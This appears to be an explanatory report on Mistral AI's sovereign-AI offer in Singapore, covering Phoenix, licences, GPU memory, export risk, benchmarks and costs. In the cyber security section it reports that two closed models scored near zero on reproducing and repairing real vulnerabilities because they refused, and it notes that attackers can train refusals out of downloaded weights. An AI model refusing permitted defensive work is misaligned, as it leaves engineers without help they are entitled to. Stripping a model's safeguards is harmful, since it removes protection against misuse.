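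Clients that train on their own GPUs pay Mistral a licence fee for Forge but nothing for computing. The finished model can remain in use after the contract ends, but the client may lose the right to use the tools that improve it.

### Who owns the custom model?

Mistral AI describes the Phoenix models as "built and owned by HTX". The partners haven't published their contract, and owning weights can mean several things. For example, HTX might be free to run Phoenix indefinitely but not to share it with the health ministry or let one of Mistral's competitors work on it. The contract matters more than usual because Mistral originally sold Medium 3.1, the model Phoenix is based on, as a closed model, so HTX couldn't rely on a public licence.

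A client should also ask whether Mistral keeps a copy of the custom weights. Weights can reveal some of the data they were trained on, so a copy in Paris would undo part of the protection the client gained by training in-house.

Mistral's licences for its published models have become less uniform. Mistral AI's *Mistral 3* announced Large 3 and its smaller relatives under Apache 2.0, a standard licence that lets anyone use, change and share the model, including for profit. Its copyright permission is permanent. Medium 3.5, from 2026, has a modified version of the standard MIT licence. NVIDIA (2026), which distributes a compressed copy of Medium 3.5, tells users to contact Mistral if they want to deploy and customise it.

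Franzen (2026) reported in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk’, a 1-trillion parameter text output model* that Mistral planned to write its own licence for Large 4. A client therefore can't tell much about its rights from the term "open-weight" alone. Before an agency builds on a Mistral model, it needs to know whether it may share its version with other ministries and whether Mistral can end the licence.

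### Who supplies the next base model?

HTX's control over Phoenix doesn't give the agency a successor to it. The Apache licence lets HTX start again from Large 3 without asking anyone, but Large 4 has already replaced Large 3 as Mistral's best model.

Training a model like Large 4 from scratch is far beyond most clients. Maier (2026), in *Le Chonk on the Scales*, puts the number of GPUs at 3,800, and Franzen reports that the training took about two months. That comes to

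3,800 GPUs × 60 days × 24 hours ≈ 5.5 million GPU-hours.

A single rack of 72 similar GPUs would need more than eight years to train the base model. Phoenix's continued pretraining on a trillion tokens probably took about 200,000 GPU-hours, so a government that adapts someone else's model does less than a twentieth of the computation needed to train one from scratch.

The client could in principle switch to a different developer for its next base model. Forge worked only with Mistral's own models at launch, but Salamanca told VentureBeat that support for other open models would follow. Mistral's cloud already offers one, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai. If Forge adds such support, clients will be able to keep their tools when they change models, though they may have to do without the original training data, part of which Mistral shared for Phoenix.

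### How much hardware does a model need?

Phoenix's 123 billion parameters take up 246 gigabytes at two bytes each. Many data-centre GPUs have 80 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone need at least four of them. Large 4's advertised trillion parameters would take up 1,000 gigabytes at one byte each and need thirteen GPUs. Maier gives the actual count as 1.05 trillion, which raises the total to fourteen.

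| Model | Bytes per parameter | Memory for the weights | GPUs of 80 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix-VL 1.5 Medium | 2 | 246 GB | 4 |
| Phoenix-VL 1.5 Medium | 1 | 123 GB | 2 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 1 | 675 GB | 9 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 1 | 1,050 GB | 14 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 0.5 | 525 GB | 7 |

Storing each parameter in fewer bytes saves money but rounds the numbers more coarsely, which can make the answers worse. Newer GPUs with more memory also help. According to NVIDIA's *mistralai / mistral-large-3-675b-instruct-2512*, Large 3 at one byte per parameter runs on a single server with eight H200 GPUs. Each GPU has 141 gigabytes of memory, for a total of 1,128. Large 4 would fit on the same server but leave only 78 gigabytes for everything else.

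A working model needs that spare memory, because it stores keys and values for every token in a conversation. Suppose Phoenix has 88 layers and each key or value is a list of 128 two-byte numbers, which is typical for its size. With its eight sets of keys and values per layer, each token takes up

2 × 88 × 8 × 128 × 2 bytes ≈ 360,000 bytes.

If 64 officers each have a 2,000-token conversation, that adds 46 gigabytes, and the total of 292 gigabytes still fits on four 80-gigabyte GPUs. But a single case file of 131,072 tokens, the longest text Phoenix can take in, needs about 47 gigabytes, so two officers with files that long would exceed the limit. This probably helps explain why HTX prefers four B200 GPUs, which have more than twice as much memory.

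Electricity is a smaller problem. In the speed tests in the *Phoenix-VL 1.5 Medium Technical Report*, the system drew 2.17 kilowatts per GPU, so one copy of the model on four GPUs draws about 8.7 kilowatts, roughly as much as four electric kettles running continuously.

Training a model takes far more memory than running it. The usual method stores each parameter along with the latest correction to it and running averages of earlier corrections, which takes about 16 bytes per parameter. For Phoenix, this comes to nearly 2,000 gigabytes, or 25 GPUs of 80 gigabytes, before the team feeds in any text. A client with one small server can run its own Phoenix-sized model but can't fully retrain it. It could train a small set of extra parameters instead, which takes much less memory but usually teaches the model less. To retrain the whole model, it has to rent a larger cluster, so part of the learning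 loop runs on someone else's machines.

### American chips

All these GPUs come from Nvidia, an American company. HTX also trained Phoenix on Nvidia chips, using older H100s for most of the later stages. Mistral trained Large 3 on 3,000 H200s and Large 4 on Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips. Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 4 (Le Chonk) is now open weight* describes the model as "trained from scratch on European infrastructure", but only the data centres are European, since the chips inside them are Nvidia's.

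The US government decides who may buy such chips. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have capped sales to most countries, including Singapore, while largely exempting close allies such as France. The Trump administration dropped the rule that May, but a later government could issue a similar one. Even a model that Singapore fully owns would be of little use if the country couldn't buy the machines to run it.

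A US ban on new chip sales would do much less immediate harm than the loss of a hosted model, because the US government has no obvious way to stop a chip that is already running on an air-gapped network. The damage would build up over several years. If 5% of the working GPUs in a 72-GPU rack failed each year and HTX could get no replacements, it would lose about 16 of them in five years. It would probably notice sooner that it couldn't add users or move to a larger model.

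Clients can stock up on spare parts and choose smaller models, but they can't remove this dependence, and neither can Mistral, which buys from the same company.

### Renting from Singtel

Organisations that can't afford their own GPU cluster may be able to rent one nearby. Mistral has signed a memorandum with RE:AI, the sovereign AI cloud business of the Singaporean telecoms company Singtel. According to TelecomTV's *Singtel’s RE:AI, Mistral AI team up for sovereign pitch*, clients will be able to use Mistral's software on GPUs in Singapore, Johor in Malaysia and Batam in Indonesia. Singtel's data-centre business, Nxera, operates the sites, and undersea cables link them. The partners are targeting customers in finance, defence, shared government services and healthcare.

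A Singaporean hospital would gain a host that answers to Singapore's courts, which neither Mistral's cloud nor an American one can fully offer. But if the hospital's work moved to Johor or Batam when the Singapore site was full, the data would come under Malaysian or Indonesian law, and the service would depend on the cables to those sites. The hospital could insist that everything stay in Singapore, but then it couldn't use the spare capacity abroad.

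The service is also "multi-tenant", meaning several clients share the same infrastructure and software keeps them apart. This is normal for a cloud service and probably good enough for a bank's customer service, but a defence agency would have reason to ask for its own machines. Singtel has to buy advanced GPUs in the same American-dominated market as HTX, so renting from a local company doesn't avoid export rules.

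Singtel and Mistral want to set up an Applied AI Centre of Excellence, where their engineers would build and test systems together. Singtel's Singapore business is to be the first customer and plans to try chatbots for customer care, assistants for the staff who run its network, and a tool that helps evaluate tenders. Neither company has published results.

### Can a client carry on if Mistral's engineers leave?

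Marjorie Janiewicz, Mistral's chief revenue officer, told Ang that delivering AI takes a model, the technology around it and forward-deployed engineers. A client that only downloads the weights has to find the technology and the engineers elsewhere.

HTX gets all three from Mistral. It uses Forge to train models and Mistral's AI Studio to turn them into working applications, and Mistral's scientists work with its teams. Under the master agreement of April 2026, Mistral will also provide training to deepen HTX's technical skills, according to Tech Edition's *Mistral AI expands Singapore partnerships for secure AI deployment* (2026). The training should make HTX less dependent over time by reducing its need for outside engineers.

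If those engineers left, Phoenix would almost certainly keep running. HTX tested its speed with vLLM, a free non-Mistral program for running language models. Applications built in AI Studio might be harder to keep if HTX's licence for the software ended.

HTX could probably retrain Phoenix as well. It employs most of the core contributors and has the data, the tests and a cluster that has trained the model before. The other core contributors worked for Mistral, however, and the technical report doesn't specify which problems they solved. HTX also has to keep its own people. OpenAI is hiring in Singapore too, and an engineer who has trained a model of this size would be an obvious recruit. If five or six of them left, HTX could struggle to produce the next version, even if it owned every file.

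HTX could test how it would manage without Mistral's staff by suspending their accounts for a month and asking its own team to repair a fault and retrain a small model. The next training contract would cover anything the team couldn't do.

A hospital or bus company with only a few IT staff is in a much weaker position. For such clients, Mistral works with NCS, a Singaporean IT services company in the Singtel group. As a systems integrator, NCS connects software from different suppliers and makes it work with the client's existing systems. Frontier Enterprise's *Mistral AI revs up expansion in Singapore with local partners* lists healthcare, transport and telecommunications as the partnership's main fields.

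A client that works through NCS depends on a company in the same city, which it can call in at short notice and sue in a local court. This reduces its dependence on Mistral only if engineers at NCS learn to repair and retrain the models themselves. If they pass every difficult problem to Mistral, the client has just added another supplier. The agreement with NCS is a memorandum of understanding, and the companies have not said how many people NCS will train.

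Mitchell notes that putting AI into practice in Southeast Asia often depends on trusted domestic partners. For example, the local defence and engineering group ST Engineering sells AGIL Trust, which detects deepfakes and misinformation, and Mistral is adding a fact-checking AI agent to it. The companies call the combination "two-layer validation" for public security agencies.

They haven't explained how the two layers divide the work, but having both could help. Suppose someone posts a real photograph of a flooded station from 2021 and says it was taken this morning. A deepfake detector would find nothing wrong, because nobody has altered the picture. An agent could search news reports, find the original and flag the false date.

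This kind of agent needs access to current outside sources, so an air-gapped version would soon be out of date. The agent also makes ST Engineering's product partly dependent on Mistral. If the partnership ended, an agency that had bought AGIL Trust could lose one of the product's two layers unless ST Engineering had both the right to keep the software and the skill to maintain it.

### A French supplier that relies on American technology

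In August 2026 Nolan wrote that Mistral, despite its talk of sovereignty, remained "somewhat dependent" on the United States for chips and cloud computing. She pointed to its expanded partnership with Microsoft, which Mistral says is meant to increase computing capacity in Europe. About 40% of Mistral's revenue comes from clients outside Europe, including American ones, so the company would have a lot to lose in a dispute with the US government.

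This gives the US government influence over the company that is supposed to provide the next model, but no control over the one that already runs on NGINE. If Mistral couldn't buy Nvidia's next generation of chips, HTX would get a weaker base model or get it later, even though its contract was with a French company. Mistral wants to build up to one gigawatt of computing capacity by 2030, with companies such as ASML committing to use it for several years. More European data centres would reduce its need for American clouds but require it to buy more American chips.

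Mistral is also a foreign supplier to its Asian clients, and France and the European Union could restrict its exports, just as the United States restricted Anthropic. The risk is greater for DSO than for a bank, because France requires licences to export military equipment, which can include software designed for military use. EU export rules generally exempt software that is already publicly available. Weights that Mistral has published are therefore hard to restrict, but a private model for a defence laboratory may not qualify for the exemption.

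Because Mistral is a French company, investigators in France can use the courts to obtain data held in its cloud, even if the client chose the European region. But as a European company, Mistral must also follow EU data-protection law, even when the people in the records live in Singapore, so their data may be better protected than it would be elsewhere. A client that runs the model on its own servers avoids most of these questions, since Mistral has no data to hand over.

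A French cut-off is much less likely than another American one, because France has been a friendly partner to Singapore and Mistral's business would suffer badly if it cut off a government client. But friendship with the United States didn't protect any ally in June, so a careful client should plan for a French order too.

### Can anyone take back downloaded weights?

Mistral answers these criticisms by saying that its clients hold the model themselves. Nolan (2026) reported in *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model* that the company pitched Large 4 to businesses worried about losing access to closed AI. Mistral says that releasing weights gives organisations the power "to own, customize, and control their AI".

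The reply is right as a technical matter, and governments can influence a release only before it happens. Mistral let government authorities, developers and security experts test Large 4 for about three weeks before publishing the weights. An authority could have objected during those weeks, but an objection would have come too late once thousands of people had downloaded the files.

A client's legal right to keep using a model depends on the licence. Large 3 is released under Apache 2.0, which grants copyright permission irrevocably, so Mistral couldn't withdraw the model from a client that follows the terms. A custom licence or private contract may set conditions that end the client's rights. A court in Paris would struggle to make Singapore's police delete a model, but a multinational company with offices in France would have to take such an order seriously.

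The client also has to download the model in advance. At a gigabit per second, downloading Large 4's 1,050 gigabytes would take about two hours and 20 minutes. Finding fourteen or more free GPUs could take months, especially if all the cloud's other customers were looking for them too. A ministry that uses Mistral's cloud and plans to move in an emergency has little backup unless it has already reserved the hardware and tested the model on it.

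Custom models need more care than published ones. A client that loses its copy of Large 4 in a fire can download another, but nobody can restore a model trained on secret records if the fire destroys the only copy. HTX therefore needs to keep a second copy of any such model at another secure site, along with the training data and a record of how its engineers used that data.

Mistral's reply is weakest on the problem of models ageing. The weights will produce the same quality of answers in three years as they do today, though for some clients that is an advantage. Salamanca told VentureBeat about companies whose products broke when the developer of a closed model replaced it with a wordier version. A client with its own copy can delay such a change until it is ready.

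But Singapore's laws will have changed by then, and attackers will have better tools. HTX can train Phoenix on the new laws itself, but it would need a new base model from an outside developer to give Phoenix the reasoning ability of a newer generation of models. If Mistral stopped supplying HTX now, officers would notice nothing in the first week and little in the first year, but by the third year HTX would probably be looking for another developer.

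## Why choose Mistral over a Chinese, American or home-grown model?

Mistral makes most sense for a client that has to run its AI on its own machines, wants help from the developer's engineers, and can't or won't use Chinese technology. Mistral is harder to choose on capability alone, because American companies have the strongest models and the best Chinese open-weight model is also well ahead of Mistral's. Mistral's prices are low, but several Chinese models are free to download too.

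### Mistral Large 4

Mistral opened a public preview of Large 4, its best model, on 6 October 2026 and released the weights on 29 October. The model is a mixture of experts with about a trillion parameters, of which it uses 49 billion per token. It accepts text and images but writes only text. Users can choose from three levels of reasoning effort, and at the highest the model reasons longer before it answers.

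The training data covered more than 160 languages, including every official language of the European Union. Mistral doesn't list the others in its announcement, so a buyer in Jakarta would be wise to test the model's Indonesian first.

Mistral Large 4 has a modified MIT licence. Cornelißen (2026), in *Mistral Large 4*, calls the licence more generous than many had feared and explains that the model is free to use unless the user sells model hosting. A hospital can therefore run it on its own servers without paying Mistral, but a cloud company that charges customers for access needs a separate agreement. It is less clear whether a government IT agency needs one if it runs the model for other ministries and bills them. Such an agency should get Mistral's answer in writing before it builds anything.

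### Coding and cyber security

The released version has a very small lead over the rivals in Mistral AI's own charts, though the company calls it the best open-weight model for coding. FrontierCode 2.0, a private test from the software company Cognition, measures whether the maintainer of a real project would accept a model's changes. On its 132 tasks, Large 4 scored 19.7% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 19.3%, a difference of about half a task.

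Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent firm that compares AI models, ran FrontierCode with its own software and got 28% for a version of V4.1 Flash labelled 1017. The different software or a newer version of the model could explain the higher score. Either way, a difference of half a task is too small to show that Large 4 is better at programming.

On a broader coding index from the same firm, Large 4 scored 48%. Ang reports that it beat GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, but Mistral itself describes the two as effectively tied. More impressively, Large 4 used 47% fewer tokens per task, which makes it cheaper to run. In blind comparisons, human graders preferred Large 4's code 64% of the time against GLM-5.3, but only 22% of the time against Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

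Mistral's charts leave out the strongest Chinese competitor, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests models on tasks at a computer's command line, Large 4 scored 41%. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 67% in tests by Artificial Analysis, more than any other model, open or closed. The omission was defensible on 29 October because Moonshot had not yet released the model's weights. It released them a week later, according to *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (问舟, 2026).

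Mistral's own chart includes the Artificial Analysis Cyber Index, which tests whether a model can find, reproduce and repair software flaws. Large 4 scores 51%, behind DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 57% and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro at 56%, although Mistral says in its summary that Large 4 leads open-weight models in defensive security.

The preview outperformed every other model on the part of that index that tests whether a model can reproduce a real vulnerability in open-source software and then repair it. It scored 82%, while Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored close to zero because they refused. A stronger model is useless for this work if it refuses to help. For example, if a port authority learned of a flaw in its cargo software, its engineers would need to show that an attacker could really use the flaw before they shut the system down.

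This advantage depends on the policies of the closed developers, which can relax their safeguards for organisations they trust, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5. A trusted organisation can have a stronger tool than Large 4 for as long as its access lasts, while everyone else has to use the public version.

Mistral AI also reports that Large 4 refused 96.6% of malicious cyber requests, the highest rate among the open models the company tested. These refusals protect clients against casual misuse by their own staff but offer little protection against a skilled attacker, who can download the weights and train the refusals away.

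### How far behind is it?

The preview of Mistral's Large 4 scored 38 out of 100 on version 4 of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests, and trailed open models from Xiaomi, Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek (Downing, 2026, *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests*). It was still the best model from outside the United States and China. Two weeks later, Willison (2026) reported scores of 58 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 55 for Kimi K3.1 Pro in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, so Mistral was about 20 points behind the best closed model and 17 behind the best Chinese one.

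The gap to those two models has probably narrowed a little, because three more weeks of reinforcement learning raised Large 4's Terminal-Bench score from 28% to 41% before the final release. But OpenAI and Anthropic have brought out newer models since October.

Artificial Analysis replaced the index on 27 October. In version 5, 60% of the score comes from tests with private questions or hidden answers, so developers can't easily train for them. Claude Opus 5.5 stayed at 58, but Kimi K3.1 Pro fell to 46. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3, the best models with downloadable weights at the time, scored only 32. Kimi may have done well on the old index partly because its developers had practised on similar questions. The new index also gives a lot of weight to science, where open models are weak:

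| Test | Best closed model | Best open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 2.0 (changes to real software) | 46% | 28% |
| Terminal-Bench-Science (scientific research tasks) | 63% | 34% |
| CritPt v2, hard questions (research physics) | 72% | 45% |
| HLE-Diamond (expert knowledge and reasoning) | 68% | 37% |

The launch results for version 5 don't include Large 4. Large 4 trailed the Chinese models on the old index, so it would probably score below the open-weight results in the table on most of these tests.

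Open models do better in results from everyday use, but Kimi still trails the leaders. 问舟 reports a ranking based on more than 17,500 real sessions in which people gave AI agents long tasks. The ranking counts signs of success and failure, such as praise, complaints and failed commands. Kimi K3.1 Pro came first among open-weight models and 13th overall.

### What it costs

Mistral charges $0.70 per million input tokens and $2.10 per million output tokens for Large 4 on its own cloud. Willison gives Kimi K3.1 Pro's prices as $2 and $10, the same as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and half those of Claude Opus 5.5. Large 4's output costs less than DeepSeek V4 Pro's did in June, so Mistral can compete on price with Chinese developers too.

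Suppose a customs department wants to summarise 100,000 documents, each 8,000 tokens long, in 1,000 tokens apiece. The bill would be about

- 770 dollars for Mistral Large 4,
- 2,600 dollars for Kimi K3.1 Pro or GPT-6.1 Sol,
- 5,200 dollars for Claude Opus 5.5.

A model that reasons at length before it answers costs more per task, because the developer also charges for the reasoning tokens. Artificial Analysis found that Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort cost $10.04 per task on its index, while GPT-6.1 Sol cost $1.27 and scored 55, three points lower. American models are therefore not always the expensive choice. GPT-6.1 Sol costs the same per token as Kimi and scores nine points higher.

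These are prices for hosted models, which give the client the least control. A client that runs Large 4 itself pays for machines instead. If a suitable server with eight GPUs costs 20 dollars an hour to rent, it costs 14,600 dollars a month whether or not anyone uses it. At Mistral's hosted price, the same money would pay for nearly 1.9 million summaries. A department that writes 100,000 a month would pay about 19 times as much to run its own server as to use the hosted model, so it would need a reason other than price to do so.

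Size also limits the choice for clients that run their own models. 问舟 points out that Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up about 1,400 gigabytes even when each is compressed to half a byte, well over twice as much as Large 4. A server with eight H200 GPUs can hold Large 4 at that compression with plenty of room for long conversations, but Kimi would need a second server. Kimi also uses about 104 billion parameters per token, twice as many as Large 4, so each answer takes roughly twice the computation.

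### Do Chinese models come without the tools and engineers?

Chinese open-weight models are already widely used in Southeast Asia. Ang reports that AI Singapore built its latest SEA-LION model on Alibaba's Qwen. The Singaporean bank OCBC runs more than 30 internal tools on open models, including DeepSeek.

Marjorie Janiewicz, Mistral's chief revenue officer, says clients need a model, the technology around it and forward-deployed engineers. She told Ang that with Chinese models, usually "one, or multiple, of those components are missing". She said this keeps companies from reaching production, where staff or customers rely on a system every day.

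OCBC is a good counterexample. The bank has more than 30 working tools, well past the trial stage, so it evidently found the software and engineers it needed, either in-house or from other suppliers. A large bank already employs many programmers, so it may need little from a model's developer beyond the weights. But the case doesn't completely refute Janiewicz. Ang doesn't say how many of the tools use Chinese models or how well they work, and the tools are internal, so an employee can catch a mistake before a customer sees it.

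SEA-LION is a weaker test of her argument because it is a model rather than a finished application. It shows that a capable team can adapt Qwen to the region's languages without Mistral's help, but AI Singapore exists to do this kind of research. A regional hospital group or mid-sized manufacturer that downloaded Qwen would still have to find someone to connect it to patient records or machine logs.

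Janiewicz is probably right about such clients, but the help doesn't have to come from the developer. A local IT company can install Qwen as easily as Large 4, and free programs for running language models support both. Singtel's planned service with Mistral will rent out GPUs as well as finished AI services, according to Compare the Cloud's *Singtel's RE:AI and Mistral AI agree sovereign AI cloud deal for Singapore*. A client could presumably run a Chinese model even there. Alibaba is also a large cloud company with data centres in Singapore, so at least one Chinese developer can offer much of the technology around the model.

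Mistral's engineers are an added reason to choose it when a client wants to change the model itself. HTX and DSO both have strong technical teams and could have downloaded a Chinese model for free, but they paid for a partnership. HTX received some of Mistral's original training data, and DSO learned how to train a mixture of experts at scale. A local installer can't usually supply either. Few organisations need them, so this is a much stronger reason for a defence laboratory than for an ordinary company that wants a staff assistant.

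Mensch makes a related promise in a Computer Weekly interview, saying Mistral gives customers its software so that "even if we disappear, they still can maintain it". Customers could also keep using Chinese open weights if the developer disappeared. Mistral's promise is worth more only if the customer also receives the tools around the model and has staff who can use them.

### American laboratories in Singapore

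Mistral's hands-on support may set it apart from Moonshot or DeepSeek, but not from OpenAI, because American companies can offer engineers too. OpenAI has committed 300 million Singapore dollars to its work in Singapore and agreed to train forward-deployed engineers there. It has promised more technical jobs there than Mistral plans to have staff in the whole region. Google DeepMind more than doubled its Asia-Pacific team in a year and has opened a research laboratory in Singapore, with scientists and engineers who work on its Gemini models. Nvidia is setting up its embodied AI laboratory.

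A company can have a laboratory in Singapore without running its models there. OpenAI has let business customers store their data in Singapore since 2025, which can satisfy rules on where records are kept. But the customer still doesn't control the model, and OpenAI would have to obey an American order to suspend the service. The same is true of Anthropic, whose customers use Claude on its servers or through cloud companies such as Amazon.

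Google goes further and has, since 2025, offered Gemini on servers that clients can keep in their own buildings and disconnect from the internet. This weakens one of Mistral's main selling points, because a security agency can now keep its data in-house and still use a leading closed model. But the client can't study or retrain the weights as it could with an open model, and it depends on an American company for repairs and new versions. Google's offer may be good enough for an agency that mainly worries about leaks, but probably not for one that worries about an American cut-off.

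Some American models also have open weights. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super came within two points of Phoenix on the Home Team's vocabulary and procedures without any training for Singapore. A client would keep its copy of the model even if the US government stopped Nvidia from releasing a successor. Nemotron is a serious alternative to Mistral for a client that wants a dependable model for general office work, and it needs a small fraction of Large 4's memory.

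### Home-grown models

Singapore's "home-grown" models are mostly foreign models adapted locally. AI Singapore used American base models for SEA-LION before it moved to Qwen. It could switch because it had kept its own collection of Southeast Asian text and its own tests, which it could reuse with a new base model. A Mistral client could protect itself in the same way.

The arrangement leaves Singapore dependent on Alibaba for the next Qwen model. Alibaba could keep its best models closed, or the Chinese government could restrict their release. AI Singapore would then have to stay with an ageing base model or choose another developer, possibly Mistral. Training a large model from scratch would remove this dependence but cost far more.

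Chinese rules require public AI services to reflect the state's "core socialist values", and a Chinese base model may still reflect them to some extent after it is adapted. This is unlikely to affect a model that helps farmers identify crop diseases, but a foreign ministry would have to check how the model summarises reports on Taiwan or the South China Sea. Running the model on an air-gapped network stops data from reaching China but doesn't change what the model has learned. If a country's armed forces work closely with the United States, their American partners may also object to Chinese software.

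The main options at the end of 2026 compare as follows. Prices are in dollars per million tokens of input and output.

| | Mistral Large 4 | Chinese open-weight models | American closed models | SEA-LION |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | behind the best of both countries | Kimi close to the leaders in some coding, far behind in science | strongest overall | weaker in general, adapted to local languages |
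| Hosted price | 0.70 and 2.10 | 2 and 10 (Kimi K3.1 Pro) | 2 and 10 (GPT-6.1 Sol) to 4 and 20 (Claude Opus 5.5) | free to download |
| Licence | free unless the user sells hosting | usually free, but terms vary | service contract | free to use |
| Where it can run | client's machines, Mistral's cloud | client's machines, any willing cloud | mostly the developer's or a partner's cloud | client's machines |
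| Support | developer's engineers in Singapore | mostly the client's staff or local firms | growing teams in Singapore | AI Singapore |
| Main political risk | France or the EU restricts new versions | partners object, or China stops new releases | an American order ends the service | the next foreign base model may not come |

Mistral's best clients are those that can rule out the stronger alternatives. A defence agency may reject Chinese models because of its allies and American hosted models because access could be cut off. That leaves few suppliers that offer both a large open-weight model and engineers who know how to train one. A shipping company with no such constraints has much less reason to choose Mistral.

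### When is a weaker model good enough?

The gap between a model and the leading ones matters most in long tasks that the model completes alone. Suppose a program needs 20 changes to work with a new database, and each has to be right. A model that gets each change right 99% of the time finishes the job correctly about 82% of the time (0.99^20). At 97% per change, that drops to 54%. A difference that is hard to notice in a single answer can therefore determine whether an agent is useful. The gap also matters in scientific research, where most open-weight models that Artificial Analysis tested on Terminal-Bench-Science scored below 10%.

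For short tasks that a person checks, however, a client can reasonably choose a model on price and control. A clerk can compare a summary of a four-page complaint with the original in a few minutes, and several models at very different prices will write a good one. Sorting letters by subject and filling in forms are similar.

The cost of mistakes can outweigh the price of the model, however. A simple estimate is

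cost per document = price of the model + (error rate × cost of fixing an error).

In the customs example, Large 4 costs about 4.4 cents less per summary than Claude Opus 5.5. If fixing each wrong summary takes ten dollars' worth of an officer's time, an error rate just half a percentage point lower would cover Opus's higher price. The savings on tokens matter only when the two models are almost equally reliable or when mistakes cost very little.

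A model trained on a particular subject can outperform a generally stronger model on that subject. Phoenix lost to Qwen 3.5 on most general tests but beat it by 25 points on Singapore's laws, because its developers had trained it on them. The same can happen in a factory whose fault codes appear in no public text, or in a hospital with its own abbreviations. Even a much more capable general model cannot interpret these codes and abbreviations unless someone supplies the right documents with each question.

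A client can compare the models by testing them on its own work, but small tests are easy to misread. If a model handles 160 of 200 sample cases correctly, its true success rate could plausibly be from 74% to 85%. A test of that size is enough to rule out a model that can't read the client's forms, but telling two good models apart usually takes a thousand cases or more.
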